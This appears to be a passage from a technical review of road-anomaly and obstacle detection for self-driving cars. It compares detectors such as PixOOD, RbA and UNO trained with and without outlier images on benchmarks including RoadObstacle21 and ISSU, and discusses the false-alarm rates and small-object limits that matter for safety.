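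In the obstacle track (RoadObstacle21), only the road ahead is scored, and anything on it that a car can't drive over is an obstacle. The group took 222 of the 327 photographs. The scenes are in Switzerland and Germany, some of them at night or in snow. The obstacles, which include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, cover just 0.12% of the pixels. Another track uses 1,043 photographs from Lost and Found, excluding those that show children or bicycles.

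The objects in these photographs were physically present in the scene, so they have real shadows and the right size for their distance, and a detector cannot use insertion cues to find them. Chan and colleagues keep the labels private and score all submissions on their own server, which makes it hard to tune a detector to the test objects.

### Leading scores with and without outlier training

The table combines results from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) and *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025). Each cell lists AP, then FPR95.

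| Detector | Trained with outliers? | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | Yes | 96.6% / 2.5% | 90.6% / 0.07% |
| UNO | Yes | 96.3% / 2.0% | 93.2% / 0.2% |
| UEM | Yes | 95.6% / 4.7% | 94.4% / 0.1% |
| RbA | Yes | 94.5% / 4.6% | 95.1% / 0.08% |
| MultiShiftSeg (from *Generalize or Detect?*) | Yes | 91.9% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 0.07% |
| UNO, no outside images | Artificial ones only | 96.1% / 2.3% | 89.0% / 0.6% |
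| Maskomaly | No | 93.4% / 6.9% | not listed |
| cDNP | No | 88.9% / 11.4% | not listed |
| RbA | No | 86.1% / 15.9% | 87.9% / 3.3% |
| PixOOD, all classes | No | 86.0% / 25.0% | 82.6% / 0.5% |
| PixOOD, road and sidewalk only | No | not suitable | 88.9% / 0.3% |

The best detector trained without outliers scores about three points of AP below the leader on the anomaly track and six below on the obstacle track. The version of UNO that uses no outside images nearly matches the leader on the anomaly track, but Vojíř and colleagues point out that it still trains on synthetic anomalies.

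In the 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues, the six detectors with the highest AP on the obstacle track, from 92.0% to 95.1%, were all trained with outliers. On the Lost and Found track, PixOOD, which trains without outliers, came first with 85.1%, and the best outlier-trained method reached 83.7%. Outlier training does not guarantee a good result. PEBAL, which did well on Lost and Found after training on pasted COCO objects, has an AP of 5.0% on the obstacle track, where plain softmax confidence reaches 15.7%.

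These rankings mix different networks, pretraining and street images, so they can't show how much the outliers contributed.

### The same network with and without outliers

When trained with outliers, RbA gained 8.3 points on the anomaly track and 7.3 on the obstacle track, while UNO gained 0.2 and 4.2. The RbA gains are less certain because Vojíř and colleagues list 94.5% and 95.1% for the outlier-trained detector, while Mu and colleagues list 90.9% and 91.8%. The two tables evidently refer to different versions of RbA. With the lower figures, the gains shrink to 4.8 and 4.0 points.

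Shoeb and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They built a segmentation network on DINOv2, a general-purpose network that learned image features from a large collection of unlabelled photographs. They measured softmax entropy with and without the entropy training on COCO objects that Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk introduced.

| Anomaly score | Obstacle track, AP / FPR95 | Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 |
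|---|---|---|
| Entropy, no outliers | 42.7% / 4.3% | 36.9% / 14.9% |
| Maximum logit, no outliers | 42.7% / 4.3% | 60.2% / 12.9% |
| Entropy, trained with COCO outliers | 81.5% / 1.0% | 85.4% / 1.2% |

Outlier training roughly doubled the AP of the entropy score but lowered segmentation accuracy on known classes by about two points. (The identical AP for the two untrained scores on the obstacle track may be a copying error, since they differ so much on Lost and Found.) Good general-purpose features were clearly not enough by themselves, but a better way of computing the anomaly score seems to make up for the missing outliers, at least on the road. PixOOD also uses DINOv2 features without outlier training, and it scores 88.9% and 85.1% on these two tracks.

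### How PixOOD works without outliers

PixOOD leaves DINOv2 frozen and works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels. For each patch and each known class, it computes two numbers:

1. A small network, trained on ordinary labelled street images, gives the patch a score for the class.
2. A second module measures how far the patch's features are from the nearest of up to 1,000 typical examples of the class. Many examples are necessary because a wheel and a windscreen look nothing alike, although both are "car".

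Together, the two numbers form a point $\mathbf{z}$ in a plane. PixOOD fits a Gaussian distribution to the points of known patches. For unknown objects it simply assumes a very broad Gaussian, so it needs no examples of them. The anomaly score $s$ depends on the ratio of the two densities:

$$r(\mathbf{z})=\frac{p(\mathbf{z}\mid\text{known})}{p(\mathbf{z}\mid\text{unknown})},\qquad s=1-F(r(\mathbf{z}))$$

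$F(r)$ is the share of known patches whose ratio is $r$ or lower. If only 2% of known patches have a ratio as low as a crate's, the crate's score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.95 would flag about 5% of known patches, so the useful thresholds are above 0.95.

The full method, which uses both softmax confidence and the distance, performed better than either alone. Averaged over RoadAnomaly, Fishyscapes Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21, with only the road counted, AP was 73.9% with softmax confidence alone, 81.1% with the distance alone and 94.8% with the full method.

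The version that scores best on the road treats only road and sidewalk as familiar. It would flag every building and tree, but the obstacle and Lost and Found tracks don't score those areas. The version that covers all classes reaches 82.6% on the obstacle track, about the same as the entropy detector that Shoeb and colleagues trained with outliers. On Lost and Found it reaches 64.2%, 21 points below that detector. Detection trained without outliers therefore works best when another part of the system has already located the road.

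This difference also distorts a comparison in *LARAD*, which reports an AP of 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found against PixOOD's 93.6%. Mu and colleagues attribute the gap to their detector's lower sensitivity to tiny obstacles. But PixOOD's 93.6% was measured only on road pixels. On whole images, PixOOD's all-class version reaches 69.4%.

PixOOD's success weakens the case for inserted outliers but does not settle it. Vojíř and colleagues object to such outliers in principle, because any choice of them is an assumption about what an anomaly looks like. Their detector, PixOOD, avoids that assumption, but it flags whatever looks unlike its training streets, including mountains and the soft roof of a convertible. Training with outliers may reduce such mistakes, but only if the training streets are varied enough.

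### Animals in both COCO and the test photographs

COCO's categories include dogs, sheep, cows, horses and zebras. RoadAnomaly also shows "zebras, cows, or sheep", according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), and the anomaly track shares many of its photographs. A detector trained on pasted cows labeled "unknown" can therefore flag a real cow by learning one extra category that covers cows, sheep, sofas and the other COCO objects, without learning to recognize unfamiliar objects in general.

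This could mislead. Suppose detector A has learned such a list and finds 95% of the objects on it but only 20% of all others, while detector B responds to unfamiliarity and finds 75% of both groups.

| Share of test objects on the list | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 20% | 35% | 75% |

On a test set full of animals, A looks better. On a road with lost cargo, it would miss most hazards.

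No study seems to have run the direct test, which is to train the same segmentation network on COCO objects with and without the overlapping categories and compare its results on the web photographs. The closest evidence is mixed. SynOE-OD's smaller detector lost at most 1.5 points when its training list omitted the test objects, but POC's alternative list, which was nearly half animals, gave better results on web photographs than the COCO classes did.

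An indirect check is to compare how much training with outliers helps on test sets that share many or few object categories with COCO. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes RoadAnomaly as containing animals and unusual vehicles, while Lost and Found mostly contains boxes and debris, which are not COCO categories. If detectors mainly learned the COCO categories, outliers should help far more on RoadAnomaly than on Lost and Found. Vojíř and colleagues report AP on whole images for three detectors based on Mask2Former. One of them, EAM, combines scores for regions and single pixels.

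| Detector | RoadAnomaly, without → with outliers | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, without → with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| RbA | 78.7% → 85.4% | 61.8% → 66.2% |
| EAM | 69.4% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 82.7% |
| UNO | 82.4% → 88.5% | 74.8% → 81.9% |

Only RbA gained more on the animals than on boxes and debris. EAM gained 29 points on boxes and debris and nothing on RoadAnomaly. List learning can't explain EAM's result, but it could account for part of RbA's and UNO's gains on RoadAnomaly. The check is rough because Lost and Found also shares its camera set-up with Cityscapes, which may have raised the gains on that dataset.

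The data ablation in *LARAD* offers a little more evidence. Mu and colleagues think that COCO objects teach a network to look for unusual textures, so they moved ordinary Cityscapes objects onto the road and removed implausible results by hand, which left over 6,000 images. On RoadAnomaly, AP was 89.4% with COCO objects, 92.1% after adding a second set of road anomalies, and 94.1% after also adding the rearranged Cityscapes objects. The Cityscapes objects improved detection in photographs full of animals, although they added no categories from outside Cityscapes. But they also added thousands of training images, and Mu and colleagues don't separate the effect of having more images from the effect of what the images show.

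Detectors trained without outliers can't have learned a list of outlier objects, because they were never trained on a cow labelled "unknown". PixOOD's all-class version still reaches 84.1% on RoadAnomaly, close to RbA trained with outliers. DINOv2's pretraining images surely included animals, which may help it represent a cow as distinct from a car. So a detector can score high on these photographs without learning a list, but a high score doesn't prove that it could handle an object its features represent poorly.

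### Indian roads

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, a test set that separates the effect of the outliers from that of the streets. It contains real photographs of crowded Indian roads. The unknown objects include water tanks, piles of sand, ropes, deep potholes and animals, all on the road or within two metres of it. The set has 980 still photographs, 132 of them taken in low light or rain, and 1,140 labelled frames from dashcam videos.

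ISSU also has its own training images without unknown objects, so the group could train the same detector architecture on Indian streets or on Cityscapes, with or without outliers. The results below are for the still photographs and give AP, then FPR95, calculated over the whole image. The PEBAL here is a version rebuilt on Mask2Former.

| Detector | Indian streets, no outliers | Indian streets, outliers | Cityscapes, no outliers | Cityscapes, outliers |
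|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 75.7% / 73.4% | 79.1% / 3.9% | 43.3% / 97.3% | 56.4% / 80.7% |
| EAM | 77.1% / 5.9% | 76.8% / 4.2% | 51.5% / 96.3% | 54.5% / 95.4% |
| PEBAL | 69.9% / 9.2% | 64.5% / 4.4% | 38.8% / 96.6% | 48.3% / 64.9% |

Training on streets like those in the test images helped much more than training with outliers. RbA trained on Indian streets without outliers did 19 points better than RbA trained on Cityscapes with them. When the test streets were familiar, outliers raised AP for one detector and lowered it for the other two, but they reduced FPR95 for all three, and greatly for RbA. They seem to help most with the objects that are hardest to find. When the test streets were unfamiliar, outliers raised AP in every case, by 3 to 13 points, but FPR95 remained far too high.

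FPR95 is high because detectors based on Mask2Former miss some objects completely. Detecting 95% of the unknown pixels then requires a threshold so low that the detector flags most of the image. PixOOD, which judges each patch separately, has less of this problem. When trained on Cityscapes and evaluated only on the road, it reached 92.3% AP and 5.1% FPR95, compared with 76.1% and 68.9% for RbA with outliers. On whole images the ranking reversed, and PixOOD's all-class version fell to 26.6% AP.

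The dashcam frames were even harder. EAM trained on Indian streets without outliers had the best AP on whole images, at 45.2%. This suggests that the scores above 95% on SegmentMeIfYouCan are a poor guide to how well models perform with cheap cameras in crowded traffic.

### What a safety argument needs besides the score

A safety argument requires estimates of how often a car will miss a hazard or brake unnecessarily. AP and FPR95 do not measure either rate.

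Every photograph in the two main tracks contains at least one unknown object, whereas a car may drive for days without meeting any. The sample is also small. Even if a detector found all 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, and these were independent random examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.8% (about 3/388) at the 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is larger because the photographs show only 31 types of obstacle in eight scenes.

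None of the papers discussed here reports the number of false alarms per kilometre, but it can be roughly estimated. After its clean-up step, the entropy detector of Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk left 290 false regions in 1,203 Lost and Found photographs, or about one in every four. At 25 images a second and 50 km/h, that makes about 430 per kilometre. Many of these would be the same region in successive images, so if each region lasted two seconds, there would be about nine separate false alarms per kilometre. If a car met one real unknown object every 1,000 kilometres (an invented figure), it would get about 9,000 false alarms for each real object. Requiring a detection to persist over several images would remove some false alarms, but *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* notes that predictions are inconsistent from frame to frame, so this could also delay or suppress real detections.

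A car at 100 km/h needs about 70 metres to stop, assuming half a second to react and firm braking. At that distance, a crate half a metre wide is only 14 pixels across in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) reports that UNO's object-level F1 on the still photographs was 77.8% for large objects but 28.5% for the smallest group, roughly 7 to 16 pixels across. Shoeb and colleagues point out that SegmentMeIfYouCan's object-level measures discard predicted regions of fewer than 50 pixels. The same crate would cover an area of about 50 pixels at 140 metres.

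The benchmark uses the correct labels to pick the best threshold for its object-level measures. A car doesn't have those labels and has to use one fixed threshold.

Some detectors flag ordinary things beside the road, an error that the obstacle track doesn't count. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows RbA flagging roadside plants and distant buildings. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller PixOOD reached an AP of 87.5% on the road in Lost and Found but 0.2% on the full image. This drop probably exaggerates the problem. The smaller model's score on the road is close to that of the PixOOD version that treats only road and sidewalk as familiar, so it may also flag buildings by design. For the all-class version, Vojíř and colleagues measured a much smaller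 drop on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, from 81.2% to 69.4%. A car can restrict the search to the road too, but it has to find the road with another network, which may mistake an obstacle for the road's edge.

The original PixOOD takes 1.2 to 4.7 seconds to process an image of about 2,000 by 1,000 pixels, and a car at 100 km/h travels 130 metres in 4.7 seconds. De Martino and colleagues' version processes 75 images a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle, but they first shrank the images to 640 pixels wide. At that width, the crate 70 metres away is less than five pixels across, a third of the width of a patch. Their 87.5% on Lost and Found comes from full-size images, and they don't report accuracy on that dataset at the faster setting.
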